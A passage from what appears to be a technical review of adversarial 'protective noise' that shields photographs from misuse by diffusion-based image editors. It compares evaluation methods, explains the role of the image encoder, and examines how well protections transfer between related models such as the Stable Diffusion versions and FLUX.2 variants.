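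Both explanations predict a better match with the prompt. If the noise merely adds flexibility, the adversary gets a better edit of the owner's picture, but if the code has lost the picture, the adversary gets something closer to a new image made from the text. CLIP-S and PAC-S++ can't distinguish these outcomes because they compare the output only with the prompt. For the prompt about two cats on a couch, an output could get an ideal score without keeping the girl or the cabin. Tang and colleagues define successful misuse as an output that both follows the prompt and shares content with the source, but their scores measure only how well it follows the prompt.

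Image-text scores can also be unreliable for small edits. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* gives an example in which the description included a crown, but CLIP scored the unedited picture as a better match than a correct edit that showed the crown.

An edit of a protected image can match the prompt better and still fail, so prompt matching alone is not enough to measure protection. Abdel Magid and colleagues protected 20 portraits with DeContext and edited them with FLUX.1 Kontext, a newer editor. PickScore, which here measured how well the output matched a caption of the requested edit, rose from 21.05 to 21.84. The edit success rate fell from 82% to 21%, because their judge also required the output to keep the person's identity.

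*BODYBENCH* contains a similar case, on the same model that Tang and colleagues used. Its DefenseScore runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for less nudity and exposed skin. When the adversary's mask covered exactly the body, the score was 0.489 without protection and 0.328 with PhotoGuard, even though PhotoGuard had computed its noise for that same mask. So the noise made the output more sexualised, but it also reduced facial similarity to the original from 0.60 to 0.10. Qiwei and colleagues don't regard the loss of likeness as adequate protection, since the picture is still sexualised. With two larger masks, PhotoGuard's scores were close to the unprotected ones.

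Tang and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5, and their explanation requires an editor that starts from a noised copy of the picture, which reference editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext do not. The prompt can still gain influence in reference editors, as it did with DeContext, but through a different mechanism. It doesn't always do so, and on the same portraits Copying as Defense lowered PickScore to 18.65. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself, Salman and colleagues found that PhotoGuard's whole-process attack made edits match their prompts less well. They had expected their encoder attack to leave the prompt's influence intact, which is more in line with what Tang and colleagues saw. Whether noise helps the prompt therefore depends on the loss as well as the editor.

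### The choice of edits

Whether a protection works can also depend on the edit the adversary requests. Grebe and colleagues found that with DeContext at 8/255 on FIBO-Edit, 10% of edits within the scene succeeded, compared with 32% of those that moved the subject to a new one. The difference in protection is larger than this gap, because without DeContext, edits within the scene succeeded more often, at 67% compared with 49%. Relative to those rates, DeContext prevented about 85% of successful edits within the scene but only about a third of those that moved the subject.

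Edits that create a new scene aren't always harder to prevent than edits within the original scene. With PhotoGuard at 12/255 on FLUX.2, 6% of new-scene edits succeeded, compared with 18% of edits within the scene. A test limited to one kind of edit would therefore favour either DeContext or PhotoGuard, depending on the kind.

Measured protection also depends on the purpose of the edit. On FLUX.2, DeContext let through 54% of harmless edits and 17% of defamatory ones, compared with 91% and 75% without protection. Grebe and colleagues suggest that defamatory edits fail more easily because they depend on preserving a person's identity. In this case, a test with only harmless edits would understate the protection against defamation. Qiwei and colleagues argue that the usual tests overstate protection against nudity edits, because those tests mostly keep the person and replace the background,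 while abusive nudity edits keep the face and replace the body.

The same method, editor and budget can give very different results in different tests. At 12/255 on FIBO-Edit, DeContext let through 10% and 29% of the two kinds of edit in Grebe and colleagues' test, but 60% of portrait edits and 66% of full-body photograph edits in Abdel Magid and colleagues' test. The second test used eight times as many updates, which should have strengthened the protection, if anything. The two tests also used different pictures, instructions and judges.

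### What a sound test needs

A success rate means little without the rate for unprotected pictures. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* replaces distance with an immunization success rate, which counts an edit as prevented if two Gemini models agree that it either missed the instruction or came out badly degraded. This is a better measure, but the results don't include unprotected pictures, and some of the edits counted as prevented would have failed anyway. On Stable Diffusion 3, EditShield's score was 50% with each picture's original instruction and 26% with new ones. EditShield's loss contains no instruction, so at least part of the drop probably comes from the instructions themselves rather than from noise fitted to the original ones, and an unprotected baseline would show how much.

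The test also needs a control with random noise of equal size, to separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of adding any noise at all. Two kinds of noise with the same per-pixel limit can differ in overall size. Random values spread evenly between −16 and 16 have a root-mean-square size of 16/√3, or about 9.2, while noise from projected gradient descent can approach 16 because the method pushes many pixels to the limit. A fairer control for such noise would change every pixel by exactly +16 or −16 at random. Tang and colleagues' Gaussian noise, at 5, is smaller than either.

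An average success rate doesn't show how well an individual owner's picture is protected. In Grebe and colleagues' test with five seeds, the adversary's success rate against DeContext rose from 31.3% to 51.7%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, five attempts would have raised the rate to 85% (1 − 0.687⁵). The much lower figure suggests that some pictures resist repeated attempts, while others are easy to edit. For defamatory edits, the rate rose from 17% to 33%.

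Worst-case tests should also cover other choices the adversary controls, including the mask and the image size. In *BODYBENCH*, a protection called AdvPaint scored 0.951 when the owner knew the exact mask. The score fell to 0.739, 0.457 and then 0.283 as the adversary's mask grew beyond that one, so an average over these masks would not describe any of them well.

People need to check the ratings of automatic judges. Grebe and colleagues had people rate all 9,000 outputs in their main tests, one person per output, and Gemini was often stricter. For edits within the scene on FIBO-Edit, Gemini rated 11% as successful against EditShield, while people rated 38% as successful. In a smaller study, five people rated the same 300 outputs. Pairs of people agreed on 82% of them, and Gemini's ratings matched the majority on 87%. Ratings from Qwen3-VL, an open model, matched the majority on only 72%,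 so the results of Abdel Magid and colleagues, who used a different version of Qwen3-VL, call for caution.

These agreement percentages can overstate a judge's reliability when nearly every edit fails, because a judge that always answered "failed" would score about as well. For VETO on FLUX.2, Gemini agreed with the majority 97% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was zero.

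The results of human studies also depend on what participants are asked. In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026), 20 participants ranked protections by how well they disrupted the intended edit. A ranking can show which protection is best even if none of them prevents the edit.

Finally, a comparison should hold visible damage equal, and an equal budget doesn't do this. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' test on full-body photographs at 12/255, PhotoGuard's noise had an LPIPS of 0.12 and DeContext's 0.42, although their PSNRs were almost the same. Grebe and colleagues instead try five budgets for each method and choose the one that minimises

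$$D = \sqrt{\text{LPIPS}^2 + (S/S_0)^2}$$

where S is the edit success rate with protection and S₀ the rate without it. The equal weighting is arbitrary, and they chose the budgets on the same edits that they used to report the results, but they also publish the full curves. On FIBO-Edit, the chosen budgets happen to give VETO and DeContext nearly equal visible damage, with an LPIPS of about 0.25 for both. Gemini's verdict was then a tie for edits within the scene, at 5.3% each. For new scenes, 14.7% of edits succeeded against VETO and 25.3% against DeContext.

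## Why the image encoder is the weak point

Every protection against a latent model has to act through the encoder, even when the loss comes from the denoiser or its attention layers, because the denoiser never receives the pixels. Xue and Chen argue that these protections work because of the encoder. They say diffusion models themselves are hard to fool, and earlier attacks succeeded because they all targeted latent models. If so, protective noise relies on a component that developers added to save computation and can replace or leave out.

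### How the encoder amplifies the noise

The evidence for the mechanism comes mostly from the earlier paper by Xue and colleagues. They computed noise with AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist for anime pictures, artworks, landscapes and portraits. After putting pixel values and latent codes on a common scale, they found that the largest change in any number of the code was up to ten times the largest change in any pixel value. The budget limits only the pixels, so the optimisation puts no direct limit on how much the code can change. *CAT* (2025) describes distorted codes for nine protection methods at a budget of 16/255, though only for four pictures of faces.

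Faint changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the image's code. Suppose, in a simplified case, that one number in the code is a sum of 192 pixel values, from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in three colours, each with a plus or minus sign. If every value changes by 8 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 8 × √192, or 111. If the owner chooses each direction to match the sign, the sum moves by 8 × 192, or 1,536, about 14 times as far. Real encoders are not linear, but projected gradient descent searches for the same kind of coordinated change. The search is easy partly because the encoder processes a given picture almost identically every time, whatever the prompt or the diffusion step.

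In the older editing procedure, the denoiser receives the image only after it has been mixed with Gaussian noise. At step 500, the weights are 0.28 for the image and 0.96 for the noise. A change of 16/255 is 0.125 on the scale from −1 to 1, so in a pixel-space model it enters the mixture at 0.035, about 27 times smaller than the Gaussian noise. If an encoder first makes the change ten times larger, it enters at 0.35, more than a third of the Gaussian noise.

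But size alone can't explain the damage. Xue and colleagues also perturbed the latent code directly, with nearly ten times the budget they used for pixels, and the denoiser still estimated the Gaussian noise reasonably well. So on protected pictures too, the denoiser probably removes the Gaussian noise and recovers roughly the code that the encoder produced, but that code now represents a different picture. This would explain why Xue and colleagues saw the same patterns without any denoising. In a pixel-space model, an equally accurate denoiser recovers the owner's picture with at most some faint noise, which doesn't hinder the adversary.

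### Models with and without an encoder

To test their claim, Xue and Chen attacked three latent models and three pixel-space models. The latent models were Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and DiT-XL/2, which uses a transformer as its denoiser. The pixel-space models were Guided Diffusion, trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and the first two stages of DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model that generates a 64-by-64-pixel picture and then enlarges it. They tested DiT-XL/2 and Guided Diffusion on ImageNet photographs, and the others on a set of 400 cartoons, artworks, landscapes and portraits.

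The attack raised the denoiser's training error, as AdvDM does, and computed that error on the pixels for models without an encoder. The protected pictures were then edited by adding Gaussian noise and denoising. The table gives the FID between the edits and a reference set of ordinary pictures, so a higher value means worse edits.

| Model | Type | No protection | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
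| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latent | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latent | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT-XL/2 | latent | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixel-space | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 1 | pixel-space | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 2 | pixel-space | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

The models worked on different pictures at different sizes, so their starting values are not comparable, but the changes within each row are clear. The weakest noise more than doubled the FID for Stable Diffusion 1.4, while the strongest raised it by 1 for Guided Diffusion. The pixel-space edits changed a little at 16/255. The LPIPS between the edit and the original picture rose from 0.21 to 0.26 for Guided Diffusion, while for Stable Diffusion 1.4 it rose from 0.22 to 0.68. Leftover noise on otherwise normal edits could explain the small rise for Guided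 Diffusion.

The loss may have been too weak for pixel-space models, so Xue and Chen also tried PhotoGuard's end-to-end attack and a later version of Mist that steers the denoiser towards a target. Neither disrupted the pixel-space edits. This makes it less likely that the first result was specific to one loss, but Xue and Chen show these results only in sample images, without scores.

The comparison has other weaknesses. All three latent models use Stable Diffusion's encoder, so the experiment compares one encoder with none. The models also differ in training data and resolution. The second stage of DeepFloyd IF works from both the picture and a small copy of it, and Xue and Chen left the small copy unperturbed. A real adversary would have to make that copy from the protected file, although shrinking it to 64 by 64 pixels would probably remove much of the noise.

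Changing only the encoder gives a cleaner test. In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained Stable Diffusion's encoder on pictures with adversarial noise of up to 8/255, while keeping its codes for clean pictures close to the old ones. They left the decoder unchanged so that the encoder would still work with existing denoisers. They report that PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze were less effective at disrupting edits made with the new encoder. This evidence is strongest for noise computed on the new encoder itself, since noise computed on the old one might fail to transfer.

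The retraining also took little compute, at 5,000 steps on 100,000 pictures. It slightly improved the PSNR of reconstructed photographs, from 23.7 to 24.5 decibels on one dataset, though LPIPS got slightly worse. An adversary who swapped in such an encoder would lose very little reconstruction quality.

### Why the denoiser is hard to attack

A denoiser's training on Gaussian noise doesn't fully explain why it withstands noise that an algorithm has computed to mislead it. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Preventing Latent Diffusion Model-Based Image Mimicry via Angle Shifting and Ensemble Learning* (2025), propose two further reasons. The first follows from the denoising step. If $\delta_z$ is the disturbance in the latent code, the step produces, before any fresh Gaussian noise,

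$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(z_t + \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\delta_z - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,n_\theta\!\left(z_t + \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\delta_z,\,t\right)\right)$$

The estimate $n_\theta$ partly points in the same direction as $\delta_z$, so subtracting it cancels some of the disturbance. Raising the squared error increases this cancellation, because one way to raise the error is to make the estimate larger, including the part that cancels. In an example at step 100, the part of the disturbance that survived shrank as the optimisation went on.

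Second, the gradients are unstable. Different draws of Gaussian noise push the code in irregular directions, and different kinds of change work best at different diffusion steps. An attack can therefore fail even if a harmful perturbation exists, so failed attacks are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem.

Li and colleagues replaced the squared error with a loss that depends only on the direction of the estimate, averaged the gradients from several steps, and kept the Gaussian noise fixed. On portraits, the LPIPS of the edits rose to 0.44, compared with 0.42 for AdvDM and 0.28 for PhotoGuard. The improvement over AdvDM is small, but the larger gap between AdvDM and PhotoGuard suggests that the denoiser's gradient can help find a damaging change in the code, even if the encoder is what amplifies the perturbation.

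Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, found the same resistance in small experiments. They computed noise directly on latent codes, bypassing the encoder, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the perturbed codes. These codes decoded to pictures in an oddly altered style, which the fine-tuned model reproduced with little further damage.

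Yang and colleagues also attacked a pixel-space U-Net, a denoiser that shrinks the image through successive blocks and then enlarges it. The features of clean and protected pictures hardly differed in the shrinking half or in the middle. They diverged in the enlarging half, then converged before the output. Yang and colleagues suspect they converged because shortcuts carry early features, which the noise has barely changed, to the later blocks.

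### An attack on pixel-space models

Shih, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, target the middle of the U-Net instead of its output:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}\left[W_2\!\left(U_{\text{mid}}(x_t),\, U_{\text{mid}}(x'_t)\right)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{\ell} W_2\!\left(\phi_\ell(x),\, \phi_\ell(x')\right) \le \kappa$$

Here $x'$ is the protected picture, $U_{\text{mid}}$ gives the features in the middle block, and $\phi_\ell$ gives the features in layer ℓ of an image classifier. The distance $W_2$ compares the average and the spread of two sets of features. The constraint replaces the usual limit on pixel changes, so a single pixel value may change by more than 8 or 16 as long as the classifier's features stay within the limit κ. Shih and colleagues also optimise the picture's code in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and decode it, which makes the changes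 look more natural. The target model has no autoencoder, so this one is used only to shape the noise.

They tested this method, AtkPDM+, with 30 pictures on each of three small models that generate churches, cats or faces at 256 by 256 pixels. The models take no prompt, so an "edit" here is the model's own variation on a picture, starting from step 500. Each table cell gives the LPIPS between the original and the protected picture, which indicates the visible damage, followed by the LPIPS between their edits.

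| Pictures | AdvDM, pixel-space model | AtkPDM+, pixel-space model | AtkPDM+, latent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 0.73, 0.17 | 0.13, 0.33 | 0.20, 0.66 |
| Cats | 0.65, 0.10 | 0.09, 0.18 | 0.16, 0.64 |
| Faces | 0.64, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.24 | 0.14, 0.63 |

The AdvDM column supports Xue and Chen, perhaps more strikingly than their own results. AdvDM's noise badly damaged the pictures of faces, yet the model still produced almost the same edits. AtkPDM+ changed the edits much more with less damage to the pictures, mostly because of its loss. When Shih and colleagues put the older loss into the same framework, with the same visible damage of 0.13 on the church pictures, the edits changed by only 0.08 instead of 0.33. So pixel-space denoisers do have a weakness, but the usual losses don't exploit it.

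The weakness in pixel-space models looks smaller than the encoder's. For faces, the method caused about the same visible damage on both kinds of model, but the edits changed by 0.63 on the latent model and 0.24 on the pixel-space one. On DeepFloyd IF, the only text-to-image model among the pixel-space targets, they changed by 0.10. These figures are only distances, and three of the four pixel-space models had no instruction to follow, so the results can't show how often an adversary would fail to get a requested edit.

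Shih and colleagues therefore refute the broad claim that pixel-space models cannot be attacked successfully, at least for small models and with a looser constraint. The narrower claim still holds that attacks designed for latent models fail on pixel-space ones. On their conference poster, they accept that pixel-space diffusion can resist pixel-level attacks but argue that it remains vulnerable to perceptual ones.

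### Transformer editors and newer encoders

On recent editors, attacks on attention do better than attacks on the encoder, which seems at first to contradict the encoder account. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested PhotoGuard's encoder attack on two editors with newer encoders than Stable Diffusion's. FIBO-Edit uses the encoder from the video model Wan 2.2, which turns a 512 by 512 pixel image into 49,152 numbers, three times as many as Stable Diffusion's. The table gives results at 12/255, with the unprotected figure first in each cell.

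| Editor and pictures | Edit success rate | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext, portraits | 82.0%, 78.0% | 0.91, 0.83 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, full-body | 81.6%, 81.8% | 0.78, 0.57 |
| FIBO-Edit, portraits | 80.0%, 82.3% | 0.94, 0.79 |
| FIBO-Edit, full-body | 81.8%, 81.3% | 0.84, 0.46 |

The noise clearly affected the encoder's output, because the faces in the edits became less like the originals. But the editors still followed the instructions, so pulling an image's code towards that of a grey image evidently doesn't change it in a way that stops them.

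Noise aimed at attention also passes through the encoder. The gradient runs from the attention layers back through the code to the pixels, so the encoder can amplify this noise like any other. An encoder loss rewards a large change in the code, or a move towards a chosen target, regardless of what the rest of the editor does with it, whereas an attention loss rewards changes that affect how the editor uses the picture. The encoder may therefore still turn a faint change into a large one, even though it is a poor place to define the loss for these editors.

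*Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of such growth in FLUX.2. It computed noise on the FLUX.2 encoder with a budget of only 4/255. On one test photograph, the change in the code was at least 1.54 times as large as the code itself at every picture size considered. Grebe and colleagues found that the encoder attacks PhotoGuard and EditShield can also disrupt the FLUX.2 editor.

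Guo and colleagues also explain why a large change in the code may do little to the edit. They added noise of different frequencies to eight photographs. The code shifted most when the noise was at about a fifth of the highest frequency the picture could hold, while the edits changed most at the very lowest frequencies. An owner who maximises only the change in the code will use part of the noise budget on patterns that barely affect the edit.

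Part of Xue and Chen's explanation doesn't hold for reference editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2. The denoisers they tested resisted the protective noise partly because Gaussian noise covered it, but these editors take a clean reference picture. This may be part of why attention attacks work so well on them. A pixel-space editor that took a clean reference picture would also leave the protective noise uncovered, and could be easier to attack than the older models. All the pixel-space models tested by Xue and Chen and by Shih and colleagues are U-Nets that start from a noised copy, so their results don't show how a transformer such as PixelDiT, or the pixel-space version of FLUX.2 klein, would respond to protective noise.

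### What the encoder account predicts about transfer

If the encoder does most of the amplifying, noise aimed at one encoder should also work on other models that use it. This includes models with fine-tuned denoisers or denoisers the image's owner has never seen, as long as they depend on the damaged code in a similar way. The noise should lose much of its effect when a developer retrains the encoder, as Black Forest Labs did for FLUX.2, unless the old and new encoders share weaknesses. It should have very little effect on pixel-space models.

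Noise aimed at attention needs a target with both a similar encoder and a denoiser whose attention layers respond in a similar way, so it may transfer less widely even where it protects better. In models without an encoder, transfer would have to come from similarities between the denoisers. Shih and colleagues found some sign of this when they used noise computed on their church model against a similar model trained on bedrooms. The edits changed by 0.29, compared with 0.33 on the original model, but this was a single pair of closely related models.

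## Transfer between related models

An adversary often edits a picture with a model closely related to the surrogate, such as a newer version, a compressed copy or a fine-tune shared online. Related models may share an encoder, derive from the same earlier model, or share a complete base model with small changes added. Comparing these cases tests the prediction that noise transfers to any model with the surrogate's encoder.

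### What related models have in common

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 continue training from the same earlier checkpoint and use the same autoencoder, so noise aimed at one model's encoder is also aimed at the other's. Version 2.0 has a new denoiser and a larger text encoder, but *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (Guo, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes its autoencoder as essentially a fine-tuned version of the one in 1.5. Version 2.1 continues training from 2.0. SDXL, a larger model, has an autoencoder of the same design that its developers trained separately.

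A LoRA fine-tune is more similar to its base model than any of these versions are to each other, because it leaves the encoder and the original weights unchanged. Quantisation rounds a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. This changes most weights slightly but is meant to preserve the model's behaviour.

### Noise computed on the encoder alone

The encoder in these models gives a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each number in the code, and the model draws the number from the corresponding bell curve. "Posterior collapse" is a training failure in which every picture gets the same uninformative bell curve. Guo, Lei and colleagues try to cause this failure for a single picture:

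$$L = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\frac{\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2}{v} - 1 + \ln\frac{v}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The attack sets v to 10⁻⁸, so even a small mean makes the loss much worse. In practice, it is quite close to PhotoGuard's encoder attack with a target code of zeros, plus a term that shrinks the variance. It needs only the encoder, which holds 3.39% of the model's parameters.

One experiment protected 1,000 photographs with noise computed on the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a budget of 16/255 and 40 steps. The photographs were then edited with five prompts. For "add some snow", the LPIPS between edits with and without protection was 0.620 on both version 1.5 and version 1.4. AdvDM, whose loss comes from the denoiser, also scored almost the same on the two versions (0.510 and 0.514). The versions are so similar that this test can't show whether an encoder attack transfers better than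 a denoiser attack.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL are harder targets. Guo, Lei and colleagues report that their attack scores 1.0 on both, but they rescaled each measure so that the best of five methods gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If the five methods had changed the edits by an LPIPS between 0.10 and 0.14, the best would still have scored 1.0. The scores show that the attack beat PhotoGuard, Mist, AdvDM and score distillation on these models, but not how much protection remained.

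Tests on SDXL also tend to change more than the model. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) describes a transfer test from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.1 and SDXL in which the SDXL training script enlarges the protected pictures from 512 to 1,024 pixels. Any loss of protection on SDXL could come from the enlargement, the new encoder, or both.

Separately trained encoders may still have similar weaknesses. *VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly five encoders from the Stable Diffusion family respond to small changes in a picture. In all five, the variance branch was at least four times as sensitive as the mean. An attack on the variance might therefore work on each of them, but the same noise might not work on all five.

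### From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1

Hong, Son and colleagues (2025), in *DIA*, provide a more informative test of transfer, because they report unprotected edits for every version. Their target is a way of editing called DDIM inversion. The editor runs the denoising process backwards, without adding random noise, to find a starting point from which the model would regenerate the photograph. It then denoises from there with a new prompt. If $z = \mathcal{E}(x+\delta)$ is the code of the protected picture, I is the backward run and G regenerates the picture, the two versions of DIA raise

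$$L_{\text{PT}} = \left\|I(z) - z\right\|_2^2 \quad\text{and}\quad L_{\text{R}} = \left\|G(I(z)) - (x+\delta)\right\|_2^2$$

DIA-PT disturbs the path to the starting point, while DIA-R disturbs the whole round trip. Both calculate the gradient one step at a time, which keeps memory use to 6 or 7 gigabytes, far less than PhotoGuard's whole-process attack needed.

Hong and colleagues computed the noise on version 1.4 with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255, if pixel values run from 0 to 1) and edited the 700 pictures in PIE-Bench, an editing benchmark. Each cell below gives the LPIPS between the edit and the original photograph outside the area to be edited (higher means more damage), followed by the CLIP score for how well the edit matches the prompt (lower means more disruption).

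| Target | No protection | DIA-PT | DIA-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (surrogate) | 0.10, 25.7 | 0.31, 23.5 | 0.23, 23.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.13, 25.8 | 0.23, 25.2 | 0.21, 24.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.16, 24.6 | 0.26, 23.4 | 0.24, 22.5 |

Version 2.1 damages the background more than version 1.4 does even in unprotected pictures, so without the first column, transfer to 2.1 would look almost complete. DIA-PT adds 0.21 to the LPIPS on version 1.4 and about 0.10 on each of the newer versions, so roughly half of its effect transfers. About three fifths of DIA-R's effect does. Some of the remaining effect could also be the protective noise itself, which a faithful editor would copy into the background. Hong and colleagues describe these results both as a "substantial disruptive signal" and as evidence of limited transfer between models, and both descriptions are fair.

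Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, found no such loss. The h-space is the set of features in the middle block of the U-Net, where resolution is lowest and the features are most abstract. For 250 rounds, their method alternates between training the middle block on the protected picture and changing the picture to raise the training error again. Because the weights keep changing while the method computes the noise, the noise may depend less on their exact values.

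Xu and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 4/255 and fine-tuned each target model on protected portraits with LoRA. The table gives a CLIP-based quality score for the images the fine-tuned models generated. In their usage, a higher score means worse-looking images.

| Surrogate | Target 1.4 | Target 1.5 | Target 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.9 | 21.3 | 19.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 27.5 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
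| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 30.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 29.3 | 26.8 | 29.6 |

Noise from the matching surrogate doesn't get the highest score for any of the three targets. Knowing the exact version should be an advantage, so the differences among the protected scores are probably mostly random variation. Still, all nine combinations in the table make the images look worse.

It doesn't show whether the person is still recognisable. In the main experiments on version 1.5, AdvDM raised the same quality score from 21.3 to 24.0, yet the generated faces became *more* similar to the real person, with the similarity score rising from 0.69 to 0.76. The h-space attack did reduce similarity, to 0.52, but Xu and colleagues scored the transfer tests only for quality. (Their preliminary test on Stable Diffusion 3 consists of example images.)

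### Variants of FLUX.2

Grebe and colleagues provide the best evidence for transfer within a family because they measured whether edits succeeded. They computed VETO's noise on a copy of FLUX.2 with weights quantised to four bits, using a perturbation budget of 4/255, and ran the same 300 files through four other models.

| Target | Relation to the surrogate | No protection | VETO |
|---|---|---|---|
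| FLUX.2, 4-bit | the surrogate itself | 81.00% | 3.33% |
| FLUX.2, full precision | same model before rounding | 76.67% | 6.00% |
| Turbo | LoRA that makes the model need fewer steps | 76.67% | 4.33% |
| Berthe Morisot | LoRA for a painter's style | 66.67% | 1.33% |
| Klein-4B | smaller model from the same family | 70.00% | 4.33% |

With VETO, between 4 and 18 of the 300 edits succeeded on each variant, which is too few to rank the variants. The style fine-tune's low rate is also partly due to the model itself, which produced fewer successful edits even without protection. But on every variant, VETO prevented more than 90% of the edits that would otherwise have succeeded.

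This is expected for the first three variants. Rounding barely changes the attention weights, and neither LoRA changes the encoder. VETO's loss on FLUX.2 also covers only the first transformer block, so the noise doesn't rely on everything that happens in the later blocks. *MIRAGE*'s statement that perturbations don't transfer between diffusion models is too strong for models this closely related.

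Transfer to Klein-4B is more surprising, because the model is not a direct descendant of the surrogate and its 4-billion-parameter denoiser is much smaller. But it uses the FLUX.2 autoencoder. The noise might work because it changes the code so much that any denoiser would perform poorly, or because the two models' early attention layers respond to the code in a similar way. Grebe and colleagues don't separate these explanations. It would help to know whether noise from a pure encoder attack, such as EditShield's, also transfers to Klein-4B. Guo, Lin and colleagues, who generate their noise using only the FLUX.2 encoder, do report transfer to larger FLUX.2 models.

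### Similar scores, opposite verdict

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* that protections work only when the target model matches the surrogate. The paper is mainly about removing the noise, but they also edited protected pictures with the noise left in. They computed six kinds of protection on Stable Diffusion 1.5 Inpainting at 16/255 and ran 2,100 inpainting tasks on that model and on version 2.0.

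The table gives the FID between edits of protected and unprotected pictures, where a higher value means stronger disruption. It also gives the drop in ImageReward, a learned score that predicts how much people would like an image given its prompt, relative to edits of unprotected pictures on the same version. The 8/255 column shows how much weaker the protections became on the surrogate itself when Zhao and colleagues halved the budget.

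| Protection | FID on 1.5 | FID on 2.0 | FID on 1.5 at 8/255 | ImageReward drop on 1.5 | ImageReward drop on 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 69.9 | 67.5 | 43.0 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Mist | 71.8 | 68.0 | 43.0 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Score distillation | 42.6 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| AdvDM | 60.4 | 56.1 | 37.2 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| DiffusionGuard | 53.5 | 45.8 | 35.5 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| AdvPaint | 78.8 | 67.4 | 40.5 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

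These figures show good transfer. For every protection, moving to version 2.0 lowered the FID much less than halving the budget did. PSNR was between 13.8 and 16.0 decibels on both versions, and for four of the six protections it was slightly lower on 2.0, which means more disruption. Zhao and colleagues cite DiffusionGuard, where PSNR rose from 15.24 to 15.32, as a sign that protection weakens across models, but a difference of 0.08 decibels is too small to support that.

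Zhao and colleagues' case for poor transfer depends mainly on another test, with five editors outside the Stable Diffusion family: Seedream, Qwen-Image, Step1X-Edit, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro. All five edited the protected pictures about as well as the originals, though Zhao and colleagues show this only in example images. When they computed PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist noise on Step1X-Edit itself, the edits changed a lot, with an FID of 118 to 126. So Step1X-Edit isn't immune to such noise, and the mismatch between models is the more likely reason why noise from Stable Diffusion had so little effect.

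### Why the verdicts differ

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as another model. Zhao and colleagues count both version 2.0 and Gemini as mismatches, although only version 2.0 has an autoencoder descended from the surrogate's. Their scores for version 2.0 alone are close to what Xu and colleagues found for version 2.1.

Hong and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile, because DIA lost up to half of its effect in the same move from version 1 to version 2. The loss function probably explains part of this. DIA follows one denoiser through a chain of steps, and the different denoiser in version 2.0 would take a different path. PhotoGuard's encoder attack doesn't use the denoiser. Measured by ImageReward, PhotoGuard and Mist lost none of their effect on version 2.0, while DiffusionGuard, which targets the early denoising steps, lost about a third. AdvDM doesn't fit this pattern,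 because it also attacks the denoiser but its small effect grew.

The tasks also differ. Inversion depends on the model retracing its own steps accurately, and inpainting gives the model a large area to fill in from the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the denoiser's weights, so noise that works against it must already tolerate some change in them. This could be one reason the h-space attack's effectiveness seems not to depend on the model version. None of these experiments tests the same noise on all three tasks, so they don't show how much each task contributes.

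Finally, the scores compare edits with different reference images. Hong and colleagues compare each edit with the original photograph, so even an edit of an unprotected picture shows some damage, which has to be subtracted to isolate the effect of the protection. Zhao and colleagues compare each edit with the edit of the unprotected picture, so the damage without protection is zero by definition. Only Grebe and colleagues checked whether the adversary got the requested picture, and they did so for a single protection.

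### Which kinds of sharing carry the noise

A shared base checkpoint is the best predictor of transfer. The evidence for this is edit success on quantised and full-precision weights, a distilled model and a style fine-tune. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion are nearly as close, though the evidence for them is distances and quality scores rather than edit success. Qiu and colleagues also report that VOID transfers to LCM, a fast distilled relative of Stable Diffusion.

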